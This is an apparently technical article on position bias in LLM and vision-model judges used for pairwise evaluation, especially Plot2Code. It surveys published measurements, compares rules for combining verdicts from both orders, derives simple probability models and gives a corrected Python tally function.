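Zheng and colleagues made their test deliberately hard by using pairs of very similar answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then showed each pair of answers to three judges in both orders. They repeated the test with different names for the two assistants. The table gives percentages of pairs, and some rows total less than 100 because a few of the judges' replies broke the required format.

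| Judge | Names in the prompt | Consistent | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 | changed | 66.2 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | changed | 51.2 | 38.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-v1 | changed | 56.2 | 11.2 | 28.7 |

With the default names, GPT-4 favoured the first slot on 24 pairs and the second on 4. A judge with no preference would produce a split that uneven about twice in 10,000 tries, so GPT-4 is biased toward the first slot, not just inconsistent. With only 80 pairs, the 65% consistency rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

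The default prompt always calls the first answer "Assistant A", so a preference for the first slot and a preference for the name produce the same verdicts. Changing the names controls for this, because only a preference for the slot should persist. GPT-4's results changed by a single pair, so its bias was for the slot. Claude-v1's bias was mostly for the name, but even with the new names its verdict depended on the order in about 40% of pairs, now more often in favour of the second slot.

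The wording of the prompt also affected the bias, but differently for each judge. Asking for a score for each answer instead of a winner lowered GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 51.2% but raised GPT-3.5's from 46.2% to 55.0%. No variant removed only the warning about order, but one removed both the warning and the request for an explanation. GPT-4's consistency then fell to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs, which suggests that the warning did very little for GPT-4. Adding worked examples moved GPT-3.5's bias from the first slot to the second.

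### The same test with images

GPT-4V, the judge in Plot2Code, has a position bias with images too. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared two new ways of combining LoRAs in one picture, LoRA Switch and LoRA Composite, with the usual method, LoRA Merge. A LoRA is a small add-on that teaches an image generator one thing, such as a character or a piece of clothing. GPT-4V saw a list of the required elements and two pictures, and scored both pictures from 0 to 10 on composition and on image quality. The picture with the higher score won.

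Here are the two new methods' win rates against Merge on composition:

| Method | Merge's picture first | Merge's picture second |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA Switch | 60% | 51% |
| LoRA Composite | 52% | 42% |

Both methods scored 9 or 10 points higher when their images came second, a gap about as large as the difference between the methods. If Switch had come first in its own comparisons and Composite second in its own, the two would have looked about equal, at 51% and 52%. With the opposite arrangement, Switch would have led by 60% to 42%. Zhong and colleagues average over both orders in their main results, which gives Switch a lead of 8.5 points.

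GPT-4V showed this bias even though it scored each picture separately, so asking for two scores in one prompt does not prevent it. A 9-point change in the win rate means the order changed the result for at least 9% of pairs. The true share could be much higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the win rate.

The direction of the bias seems to depend on the criterion. For image quality, the paper reports the opposite trend, which would mean the first image has an advantage, but the same sentence says the second image tends to score higher. One of these statements must be a mistake, probably the second, because the researchers then conclude that the bias varies with the criterion.

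*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on recent judges. The researchers turned comparison figures from computer vision papers into 309 questions. Each question shows the lettered outputs of two to four methods side by side in one image and asks which is best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The right answer is the output that the source paper's authors claimed was best. To test the effect of order, Vu and colleagues rotated the options through every position, so a question with the order 1-2-3 also appeared as 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

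| Judge | Same output chosen in every order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.4% | 45.6% | 44.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 41.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 44.3% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 51.1% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.5% | 56.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| Random guessing | 13.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

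Even the best judge changed its answer on more than a third of the questions. These changes hardly show up in accuracy. Gemma-4-E4B gave the same answer throughout on only a fifth of the questions, but its accuracy moved by only 1.2 points because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A steady average score is therefore no evidence that the individual verdicts are steady.

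These rates would probably be higher for Plot2Code, because swapping two candidates gives the judge only one chance to change its answer, while a question with four options gives it three. A judge guessing at random would pick the same output every time on half of the two-option questions but on only 1 in 64 of the four-option ones. The standard questions also have no reference image, and having one might make the judge more consistent.

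Instability and slot preference were separate problems. Guessing evenly would mean choosing the last option 30.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.3-codex chose it 36% to 39% of the time, a modest preference. The three Gemma models chose it close to 30% of the time, even though they were unstable and one of them was the least consistent judge of all.

The bias changed when Vu and colleagues used a second set of questions, whose prompts also included the figure's caption, so a bias measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Gemma-4-E4B now chose the last option in 50.7% of its answers, although that option was correct in only 38.8% of cases. It got 65.6% of questions right when the correct output came last and 40.7% when it didn't. The two larger Gemma models and two GPT judges chose the last option between 52% and 58% of the time. MiMo v2.5, which had leaned towards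 the last option on the first set, chose it only 34% of the time.

### Close pairs, different judges, different tasks

How close the two candidates are in quality has the clearest effect on consistency. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model.

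*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in newer models. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare all 15 pairs per question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers, while in the hard version Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the two verdicts differed, for five of the judges and a group of people.

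| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| 20 graduate students | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Every judge in the table was at least twice as inconsistent on the hard pairs. This matters for Plot2Code because two good models drawing the same plot will often produce something like a hard pair. A judge's size is a poor predictor of its consistency. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was more consistent than both GPT-5-Chat and the 30-billion-parameter model in its own family.

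The human figures combine position bias with ordinary disagreement between people, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. The models' figures also include some random variation, since the judges ran at their default temperature and some verdicts would have changed without any swap.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that randomness by setting the temperature to 0, and had three judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed its verdict with the order on 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of these and the one shown first both times on 1. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, with 273 for the second position and 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 142, with 68 for the second and 38 for the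 first. In the rest of these order-dependent cases, the judge called a tie in one order only.

The researchers also estimated a single number for each judge's position bias, expressed here as odds. Given two equally good summaries, and excluding ties, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would prefer the second by about 110 to 1, GPT-4o-mini by about 3 to 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 5 to 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bias can't be distinguished from none with these data.

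So the preference for the first slot in the 2023 test is not a general rule. I would not put much weight on the evidence in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) that GPT-4o-mini's bias reverses between tasks. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 tasks (p = 0.024), while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is well within chance. But response A was GPT-4o-mini's own answer and response B came from GPT-4o, so the judge may have preferred its own writing. The paper also describes the order inconsistently, as random from trial to trial in one place and as response A first in another.

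Consistency also depends on the task. In MT-Bench, it ranged from 36% on humanities questions and 42% on writing to 86% on mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to judges being more confident on questions with definite answers, even when their verdicts are wrong. Newer results fit that pattern only for some judges. On Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat's verdicts did not match on 28.7% of mathematics pairs and 57.1% of pairs that tested precise instruction-following. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts failed to match more often on mathematics (65.3%) than on instruction-following (49.6%). Perhaps a definite answer helps only a judge that can work it out. Comparing a plot with a reference also has a fairly definite answer, but none of these studies tested that task.

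### Why the order matters

Zheng and colleagues suspected two causes, the training data and the left-to-right design of language models, but didn't test either. A typical model processes its input in order, so it can take the first candidate into account while processing the second, but not the reverse. This difference makes a bias possible, but it doesn't explain which position should benefit or why one judge has a large bias and another has almost none.

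Vu and colleagues provide better evidence that training matters. They trained Gemma-4-E4B on comparison questions with the options in every rotated order, so that the right answer appeared equally often in each slot. Before and after training, they moved the outputs along by one slot and checked whether the model chose the same slot or the same output. It chose the same slot on 53.5% of questions before training and 27.5% after, and the same output on 36.8% before and 58.2% after.

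Training on the same questions without reordering them hardly changed how often the model chose the last option, which suggests that the reordering made the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because reordering also produced more training examples. The experiment shows that training can reduce a position bias, but not where the original bias came from.

In the same experiment, Vu and colleagues ran a version of the renaming control for images, removing the letters from the composite and referring to the options by position. The untrained model still stayed with the same position 53.5% of the time, so its bias was toward the position rather than the letter.

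*Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models performing retrieval rather than judging. The model reads a caption and picks the matching photograph from a numbered series. With eight photographs, LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, was right 98.87% of the time when the match was in position 7 and 0% when it was in position 4. It chose position 7 in almost half of all trials and never chose position 4.

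The researchers then examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing. In a sample of five cases with the match in position 4, attention peaked at the right photograph while the final output favoured position 3. They concluded that the model often identifies the right image internally but still gives the wrong answer. When they used attention to correct the output, accuracy with four random photographs rose from 67.5% to 98.7%, and the share of cases in which the model picked the same photograph in five different orders rose from 19.9% to 96.5%.

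However, attention was less accurate when the images resembled each other. With four similar photographs, picking the image that received the most attention gave the right answer only 42.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the model's normal answers. Accuracy rose to 64.4% after the researchers subtracted attention's own position bias. On separate questions about visual quality, which are probably the closest to a judge's work, even the corrected attention did no better than the normal answers (49.0% against 49.8%). This mechanism may therefore explain little of the bias in judging, even if it explains much of the bias in retrieval.

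The bias changed with the position of the correct image, so subtracting one fixed amount for each slot barely helped LLaVA-OneVision. Telling the model to avoid position bias lowered its accuracy from 67.5% to 50.5%. Xian and colleagues attribute the bias to the left-to-right design, an explanation they take from earlier work and don't test.

Feng and colleagues instead propose that inconsistency in general arises because a judge applies different criteria each time it is asked. They tested this by having the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

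### Measuring the bias of a particular judge

Since the bias varies so much, anyone using this procedure should measure it with their own judge, prompt and images. Judging in both orders already provides most of the data. The important thing is to save which slot the judge chose each time, because a final result of "tie" no longer shows it. Each pair then falls into one of five groups. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

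| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same candidate both times | 58 |
| Tie both times | 10 |
| First slot both times | 20 |
| Second slot both times | 6 |
| A win in one order, a tie in the other | 6 |

The consistency rate is 58 + 10 = 68%. The judge favours the first slot, by 20 pairs to 6. Publishing all five numbers is useful because papers define consistency differently and the rate alone can mislead. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would be 100% consistent without ever identifying the better image.

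Showing the judge some pairs twice in the *same* order makes it possible to estimate how much of the inconsistency is random. If a judge picks one candidate 86% of the time and the other 14% of the time on repeated runs of the same prompt, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, even without a swap. These numbers are realistic. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the order did vary between trials, these figures include some position bias, so the purely random part is smaller. In the invented example, if 9% of verdicts changed on a plain repeat, the swap would account for roughly 23 of the 32 points of inconsistency.

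A good test for position bias combines a sample of the real pairs with some deliberately close ones, which are easy to make by having one model draw the same plot twice. Almost any judge will look good on pairs with an obvious winner, and even a badly biased judge can call two identical drawings a tie. Claude-v1 called identical drawings a tie, but its verdict depended on the order in three-quarters of the nearly identical pairs.

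To separate the effect of an image's position from the effect of its label, the experimenter can label the first image "assistant B" and the second "assistant A". Testing both orders with both sets of labels takes four calls per pair, but a sample of the pairs is enough.

If the judge's provider offers token probabilities, they give a finer measurement than the verdicts do. Zhang and colleagues, in *BayesJudge*, assume that the judge's log-odds combine a real preference θ with a slot bias β. Take one candidate and let ℓ₁ be the log of its odds of winning when it is first, and ℓ₂ the same when it is second. Then

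ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β and ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β,

which gives

θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/4.

If the candidates are always shown in the same order, the win rate depends on both the difference in their quality and the judge's preference for a position, and more comparisons in that order cannot separate the two.

Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning from the first slot and 40% from the second. Its odds are 9 and 0.67, so ℓ₁ = 2.20 and ℓ₂ = −0.41. This gives θ = 0.45 and β = 0.65. Without the slot bias, the candidate would win about 71% of the time. In an evenly matched pair, the odds of the image in the first slot winning would be about 3.7 to 1.

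The formula assumes that the bias is the same for every pair. Xian and colleagues' results make this doubtful, so β is best treated as an average over many pairs. The formula also works poorly if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, because the probabilities are then nearly always close to 0 or 1. In that case, the slot counts from the written verdicts are the better measure.

In a test on all 132 matplotlib plots, a consistency rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a badly biased judge, but not to choose between two prompts whose rates differ by a few points.

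## Judging in both orders and deciding win, tie or loss

Zheng and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a judge's position bias out of the results. The conservative method, which Plot2Code later adopted, is to judge each pair in both orders and call a contradiction a tie. The aggressive method is to judge each pair once, in random order, so that the bias averages out over many pairs. MT-Bench used the conservative method. According to *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), so did PandaLM, another judging project from that year.

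### The rule, step by step

For each plot, call the two candidates X and Y.

1. Send the judge the reference image with X in slot A and Y in slot B, and save the reply.
2. Send a new request with Y in slot A and X in slot B. The judge must not see its first reply, or it could simply repeat it.
3. Translate the letters into candidates. In the first call, A means X and B means Y. In the second, A means Y and B means X. C means a tie in both.
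4. If both verdicts name the same candidate, that candidate wins. Anything else is a tie.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the reference is a scatter plot, X has slightly wrong marker colours, and Y has a slightly wrong axis range. In the first call X is in slot A and the judge answers A, which means X is closer to the reference. In the second call it answers A again, but slot A now holds Y, so the answer means Y is closer. The verdicts contradict each other even though the letters match. At least one verdict is wrong, and the letters don't show which, so the rule records a tie.

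Because the images swap positions, a consistent judge that prefers X answers A in the first order and B in the second. A program therefore has to translate the letters into names before comparing the two answers. If it compared the letters directly, X would win every pair when the judge always answered A, and a judge with no position bias would never produce a winner. TencentARC's script translates the letters correctly, using a separate table of names for each order.

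The tie in this example doesn't mean that X and Y are equally good. Li and colleagues say that a contradiction under their own version of the rule can mean either that the difference is negligible or that the judge's choice depended mostly on position. The rule stops position from deciding the winner, but it doesn't show which drawing is better.

Assigning slots at random and judging each pair once takes half as many judgments as using both orders, and on average it gives the same win rate. But with only 132 plots, X may land in one slot noticeably more often than the other. If the judge always picked slot A, X would win 50% of the time on average, but its win rate in a single run could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Putting X first on exactly 66 plots removes that source of error. The experimenter still can't tell how often swapping the images would change the verdict, and has no reason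 to trust the verdict on any particular plot.

Randomly assigning the images' positions makes more sense for a benchmark with thousands of tasks, where using a call to judge a new task is usually more useful than judging an old one again. Plot2Code has a fixed set of plots, so it can't use the second call on a new plot instead.

### Nine pairs of verdicts, four ways to combine them

Each order has three possible verdicts, which gives nine combinations. In the table, the first letter is the verdict with X in slot A and the second is the verdict with Y in slot A.

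| Replies | Meaning | Strict | Lenient | Forced choice | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | X, X | X wins | X wins | X wins | X wins |
| A, C | X, tie | tie | X wins | can't occur | ½ win for X, ½ tie |
| A, A | X, Y | tie | tie | tie | ½ win each |
| C, B | tie, X | tie | X wins | can't occur | ½ win for X, ½ tie |
| C, C | tie, tie | tie | tie | can't occur | tie |
| C, A | tie, Y | tie | Y wins | can't occur | ½ win for Y, ½ tie |
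| B, B | Y, X | tie | tie | tie | ½ win each |
| B, C | Y, tie | tie | Y wins | can't occur | ½ win for Y, ½ tie |
| B, A | Y, Y | Y wins | Y wins | Y wins | Y wins |

Plot2Code uses the strict version, in which a pair is a tie if either verdict is a tie or the two verdicts conflict. This covers seven of the nine possible combinations. The rule suits a study in which a false win would be worse than a missed one. If the first reply is a tie, the second call can't change the result, but skipping it would leave a gap in the consistency data.

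Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 test of GPT-4V as a general evaluator, chose the lenient version, which counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. This was reasonable for their data because each pair contained one good caption or image and one that they had altered or labelled as worse, so a tie was never supposed to be the right answer. If the judge picks X in one order and returns a tie in the other, X is the better guess.

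*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also uses the lenient version, to rank 12 image generators by how well their pictures match a written prompt. The judge has instructions to call a tie whenever the evidence is insufficient, so a tie in one order may only reflect caution. A mistaken win also has a limited effect on the ranking, because the system groups the verdicts on 15 prompts before each update. A model needs at least 9 points out of 15 to win the group, and each tie counts as half a point.

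Confusingly, Wang and colleagues call this lenient rule "conservative", the word that Zheng and colleagues used for requiring a preference in both orders. To reproduce a paper's results, readers need to know how it scored a win in one order and a tie in the other, not only that it swapped positions and resolved conflicts conservatively.

*GenArena* uses forced choice in both orders. The judge has to name a winner each time, so a tie can arise only when its two verdicts contradict each other. Li and colleagues adopted forced choice after trying a tie option on edited images. On pairs where people had preferred one image, the judge called a tie 38% to 39% of the time, but picked the wrong image only 6% to 7% of the time. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9% with the tie option and 83.9% without it.

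Some of that gain is automatic, since every tie on those pairs had counted as a miss, but guessing at random on the ties would have raised accuracy only to about 74%. If the judge's other verdicts stayed the same, it got about three-quarters of the former ties right, so it had been calling ties on many pairs that it could tell apart. That is a good reason to use forced choice with a small open judge like this one.

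But the tie option was also useful. The judge agreed with people on 65% of the pairs they had called equal, and the 83.9% figure excludes those pairs. Plot2Code probably has many such pairs, so I'd keep the tie option there unless a trial showed the judge overusing it.

Averaging, as in Zhong and colleagues' comparison of LoRA methods, gives each order half the weight and leaves a contradictory pair without a winner. This is fine if only the overall win rate matters, but less useful for finding the plots on which one model beats another. If the judge must pick a winner in each order, averaging gives the same total as the both-orders rule with each tie counted as half a win. Choosing between them then depends mostly on whether to show the contradictions separately.

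Another option is to exclude contradictory verdicts from the win rate. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*, showed GPT-4V the results of two image-search systems in the top and bottom rows of one large picture, then repeated the comparison with the rows swapped. They labelled conflicting verdicts "similar" and calculated the win rate from the remaining queries. They also report a second rate that counts similar results in a system's favour. The printed formula for this second rate mistakenly has losses in the numerator instead of similar results, but the equivalent expression beside it is correct.

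The strict, lenient and averaging rules all work on the same saved verdicts, but forced choice needs new calls, because the prompt is different.

### Asking more than twice

Two calls can't distinguish a judge that favors one position from one whose answers vary at random. More calls can reduce the effect of the random variation. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 compare screenshots of web apps that different models had coded from a written request. This task is close to Plot2Code's, but without a reference image. The judge compared each pair four times, in what they call an A-B-B-A order, so that each app came first twice. An app won if it got at least three of the four votes, and a 2–2 split was a tie worth half a win to each app.

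The particular sequence shouldn't matter if the calls are independent. What matters is that each candidate comes first equally often.

The candidate from the earlier example has a 90% chance of winning from the first slot and a 40% chance from the second. Under forced choice, with two calls it would win 36% of the time, lose 6% and tie 58%. With four calls it would win 55% of the time, lose 7% and tie 38%. With many more calls it would nearly always win, because its average chance across the two slots is 65%. A judge that always picks slot A would split its votes evenly regardless of the number of calls.

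The extra calls also buy very little at temperature 0, Plot2Code's setting, because the third and fourth would mostly repeat the first two.

*MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves an image by rewriting its prompt, generating a new version and comparing it with the best one so far. The system asks the judge 2n times at temperature 0.7, with each image first in n of the calls. Because it has to keep one of the two images, it breaks an even split at random. That works for a search, which can recover from an unlucky choice later, but it would be a poor way to report a benchmark, because a random choice would look the same as a clear preference. For their reported results, Wan and colleagues ran ten trials per pair with a different judge and reported ties separately from wins and losses.

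The next table compares the cost of each method and how often it would produce a winner if the judge guessed, picking each allowed answer equally often. The judge can answer "tie" in the first three rows and must pick one of the two images in the last three.

| Method | Calls per pair | Calls for 132 plots | Winners from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, random slots | 1 | 132 | 67% |
| Both orders, strict | 2 | 264 | 22% |
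| Both orders, lenient | 2 | 264 | 67% |
| Both orders, forced choice | 2 | 264 | 50% |
| Four-call vote | 4 | 528 | 63% |
| 2n calls, random tie-break | 2n | 264n | 100% |

These empty wins would be split equally between the two models, so they add noise without favouring either one. The strict version produces the fewest. The four-call vote produces more than two forced choices do, despite the extra calls, because three votes out of four are easier to get by chance than two out of two. Requiring all four votes would reduce the figure to 12.5%.

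For a new study on Plot2Code, the strict version is the sensible default because it matches the published code. If the judge's verdicts vary a lot across repeated runs, I'd use extra calls only for the pairs with contradictory verdicts. The experimenter should settle on that plan before seeing the results.

### How the released code counts unreadable replies

As of June 2025, TencentARC's script records an unreadable reply as "error", but the tally doesn't handle that label properly.

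The script counts a tie if either verdict is a tie or the two verdicts differ. Otherwise, it counts a win for the first model if the shared verdict is that model's name, and a loss if not.

One unreadable reply therefore produces a tie, whatever the other reply was. If the replies in both orders are unreadable, both verdicts are "error". They match and neither is a tie, so they pass the first check. The script then counts a loss for the first model because "error" isn't that model's name.

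Double errors are probably rare, but they may be more common than a low error rate suggests. If 2.5% of replies were unreadable and the errors were independent, 132 plots would produce about 0.08 double errors. But both calls contain the same three images, so an image that makes the judge refuse or exceed its length limit in one order would probably do so in the other. The same error rate could then produce about three double errors. On the 73 plots that Gemini-Pro successfully drew with the written description, each double error would add at least 1.4 percentage points to the loss rate of whichever model the experimenter had named first.

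The experimenter has to delete the lines with errors from the results file before running the script again, because the script skips every plot that already has a saved result, even if that result is an error.

If someone tests the judge on identical drawings by entering the same model name twice, both letters translate to that name. Answering A in both orders then counts as a win instead of a contradiction, so a judge that always picks the same position produces a 100% win rate.

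This replacement for the tally fixes both problems and works on the saved results:

```python
from collections import Counter

def combine(v1, v2):
    if "error" in (v1, v2):
        return "error"
    return v1 if v1 == v2 else "tie"

def tally(results):
    names = results[0]["model_1"], results[0]["model_2"]
    if names[0] == names[1]:
        raise ValueError("Give the two models different names")
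    counts = Counter(
        combine(r["round1_winner"], r["round2_winner"]) for r in results
    )
    judged = len(results) - counts["error"]
    print("Judged:", judged, "Unreadable:", counts["error"])
    if judged:
        for label in (*names, "tie"):
            print(label, counts[label] / judged)
```

It keeps the strict rule but leaves out any pair with an unreadable reply and prints the number of such pairs. A pair with one readable verdict is still left out, because that verdict covers only one order. It is better to ask the judge again and drop the pair only if the new reply is also unreadable.

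### Training the judge on swapped pairs

Zhu and colleagues object to judging twice, which they call a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. They try to remove the bias through training instead. They fine-tuned open models to imitate GPT-4's judgments of text answers, and for this experiment they added copies of the training examples with the two answers and their scores swapped. A model that relies on an answer's position will do badly on one of the two versions, so training should push it to judge the content.

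The table gives percentages of pairs. The 7-billion-parameter judges in the first three rows trained on 3,500 examples before any swapping.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 |
| 7B, swapped copies added | 78.9 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| 7B, explanation before scores | 74.4 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| 7B, 10,000 examples | 78.3 | 17.3 | 4.5 |
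| 33B, 100,000 examples | 87.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 33B, all of their techniques | 91.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4, their source of judgments | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

Adding swapped copies to the training data made the judge more consistent, but it still gave contradictory verdicts on about a fifth of the pairs and favoured the first slot far more often than the second. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 examples instead of 3,500, with no swapping, improved consistency almost as much. Since swapping also adds examples, some of its effect may come from the extra training. A larger model trained on much more data did better than either.

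The third row shows why it matters to look at both slots. When the judge explained before scoring, it leaned much less towards the first slot, but it made nearly as many order-dependent judgments as before.

As the objection says, swapping doesn't improve the judge. A contradiction still wastes two calls without identifying the better drawing, and a better judge would contradict itself less often. Vu and colleagues' experiment with rotated image options cut same-slot choices by about half, which suggests that training can help with pictures too. But most people using Plot2Code will call a commercial model that they can't retrain in this way, and a trained judge can still contradict itself. Even the best judge in the table did so on nearly 9% of pairs, which Zhu and colleagues could detect only by swapping the answers and asking again.

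Their complaint about time is also weaker for their own judge. When it doesn't write explanations, the 7B version judges 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs, so judging them again in the other order would take about three more minutes.

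## What the tie rule does to the reported numbers

A small probability model shows how the both-orders rule turns a judge's verdicts into wins, ties and losses. Suppose the judge has to pick a winner each time. It picks X with probability p₁ when X is in the first slot and p₂ when X is in the second, and the two calls are independent. X wins if the judge picks it both times and loses if the judge picks Y both times, so

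win = p₁p₂,

loss = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

tie = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

Here are the results for three invented judges:

| Judge | p₁ | p₂ | X wins | Ties | X loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Sees equal images, favours the first slot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Sees that X is better, favours the first slot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 42% | 4% |

The random judge ties half the pairs, whatever the images. The judge in the second row ties most pairs because of its position bias. In the last row, X is better and the judge usually picks it in either position, but 42% of pairs still end in a tie. A tie can therefore reflect equally good images, random noise or position bias, and the share of ties doesn't show how many come from each.

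A forced-choice judge that ties well over half of a large set of pairs must be favouring one slot. Without position bias, p₁ and p₂ would be the same number p, and the tie share would be 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. This check doesn't work on Plot2Code, whose judge may also answer "tie".

Forced choice hides how often the judge saw no difference. If a judge picks X in 60% of pairs, X may be better in 60% of them, or it may be better in only 20%, with the other 80% equal and split by coin flips. Zhang and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* that forced-choice verdicts cannot distinguish such cases. In their simulation, the estimated probability of a tie was still about 10 points too low after 1,000 forced-choice comparisons, but the error disappeared when the judge could answer "tie".

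### Half a win, or nothing

To get from three numbers to one, a common method is the half-tie score, which adds half the ties to the wins. Under forced choice it has a simple meaning:

win + tie/2 = p₁p₂ + (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)/2 = (p₁ + p₂)/2.

If a tie counts as half a win, X's expected score is the average of its chances of being picked in the two positions. This is the same as how often the judge would pick X if it saw each pair once, in a random order. Both statements hold even if the two calls aren't independent, because X's score on each pair (1, ½ or 0) is always the average of its results in the two calls.

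The other common method is to drop the ties and divide wins by wins plus losses. For the judge in the last row of the table, the half-tie score is 75%, while dropping ties gives 54/(54 + 4), or 93%. Position bias accounts for little of that jump. An unbiased judge that picks X 75% of the time in either slot would still reach 90% after dropping ties, because it would pick X both times much more often than it would pick the other image both times.

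When the judge can also declare a tie, the half-tie score no longer always equals the average of the two orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other average to ¾ of a win, but Plot2Code's strict version records a tie, worth ½. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which a judge compares hypotheses written by language models, avoids this loss by converting each verdict into a share of a win, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and averaging the two orders.

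The tie rule can change which system appears to be ahead. When Zhang and colleagues compared their image-search system with Bing on aesthetics, GPT-4V judged 150 queries and gave their system 38 wins, 48 similar results and 64 losses. Their system's score is 37% if similar results are dropped and 41% if each counts as half a win. Their main table instead reports the share of queries on which their system won or was similar, which is 57%. By that measure Bing scores 75%, so both systems are above half.

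They chose this number because someone who finds two products similar might use either, and because a win rate without ties can be based on very few queries. The second reason is a good one. In one of their tests, repeating the search query several times gave 24 wins, 112 similar results and 14 losses for aesthetics. Leaving out the ties gives a 63% win rate, but a split of 24 to 14 could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Counting each tie as half a win gives 53%, which better reflects how little changed.

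### Separating quality from position

The log-odds model from *BayesJudge* also works on the saved verdicts, without token probabilities. Let q = 2θ and b = 2β, so that the log-odds of picking X are q + b when X is first and q − b when it is second. Since odds are p/(1 − p), the odds of a win against a loss are

p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(q+b) · e^(q−b) = e^(2q).

The bias b has cancelled out. For the contradictory pairs, the odds of the judge picking the first slot twice against the second slot twice are

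p₁(1 − p₂) / [(1 − p₁)p₂] = e^(q+b) / e^(q−b) = e^(2b),

and this time q has cancelled. For the judge with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, wins outnumber losses by 54 to 4, or 13.5 to 1. It picks the first slot twice on 36% of pairs and the second slot twice on 6%, a ratio of 6 to 1. Both ratios come from two calls, so the odds in a single call are their square roots. X would win by about 3.7 to 1 without the bias, and the first slot would win by about 2.4 to 1 if the images were equal.

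In this model a tie option cancels out of both ratios, so they still work for a judge that may call a tie.

The slot counts in *BayesJudge* allow a rough check. For GPT-4o-mini, the square root of 273/27 is 3.2, and the full statistical model's estimate of the bias is about 3.1 to 1. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two estimates are 1.3 and 1.2. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, they are 28 and 110, but its counts were 794 and 1, so the ratio depends on a single pair and is very imprecise.

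The bias estimate is very uncertain even with ordinary counts. In the invented example of 100 pairs, the judge picked the first slot in both orders on 20 pairs and the second slot in both orders on 6. The estimated bias toward the first slot is 1.8 to 1, but values from about 1.2 to 2.9 are plausible.

Swapping cancels the slot bias but doesn't make it harmless. The next table shows the effect of increasing slot bias on an image that would win 75% of single comparisons under an unbiased judge. The last row uses the model's estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

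| Odds for the first slot with equal images | p₁ | p₂ | Ties | Half-tie score | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 75% | 75% | 38% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 to 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
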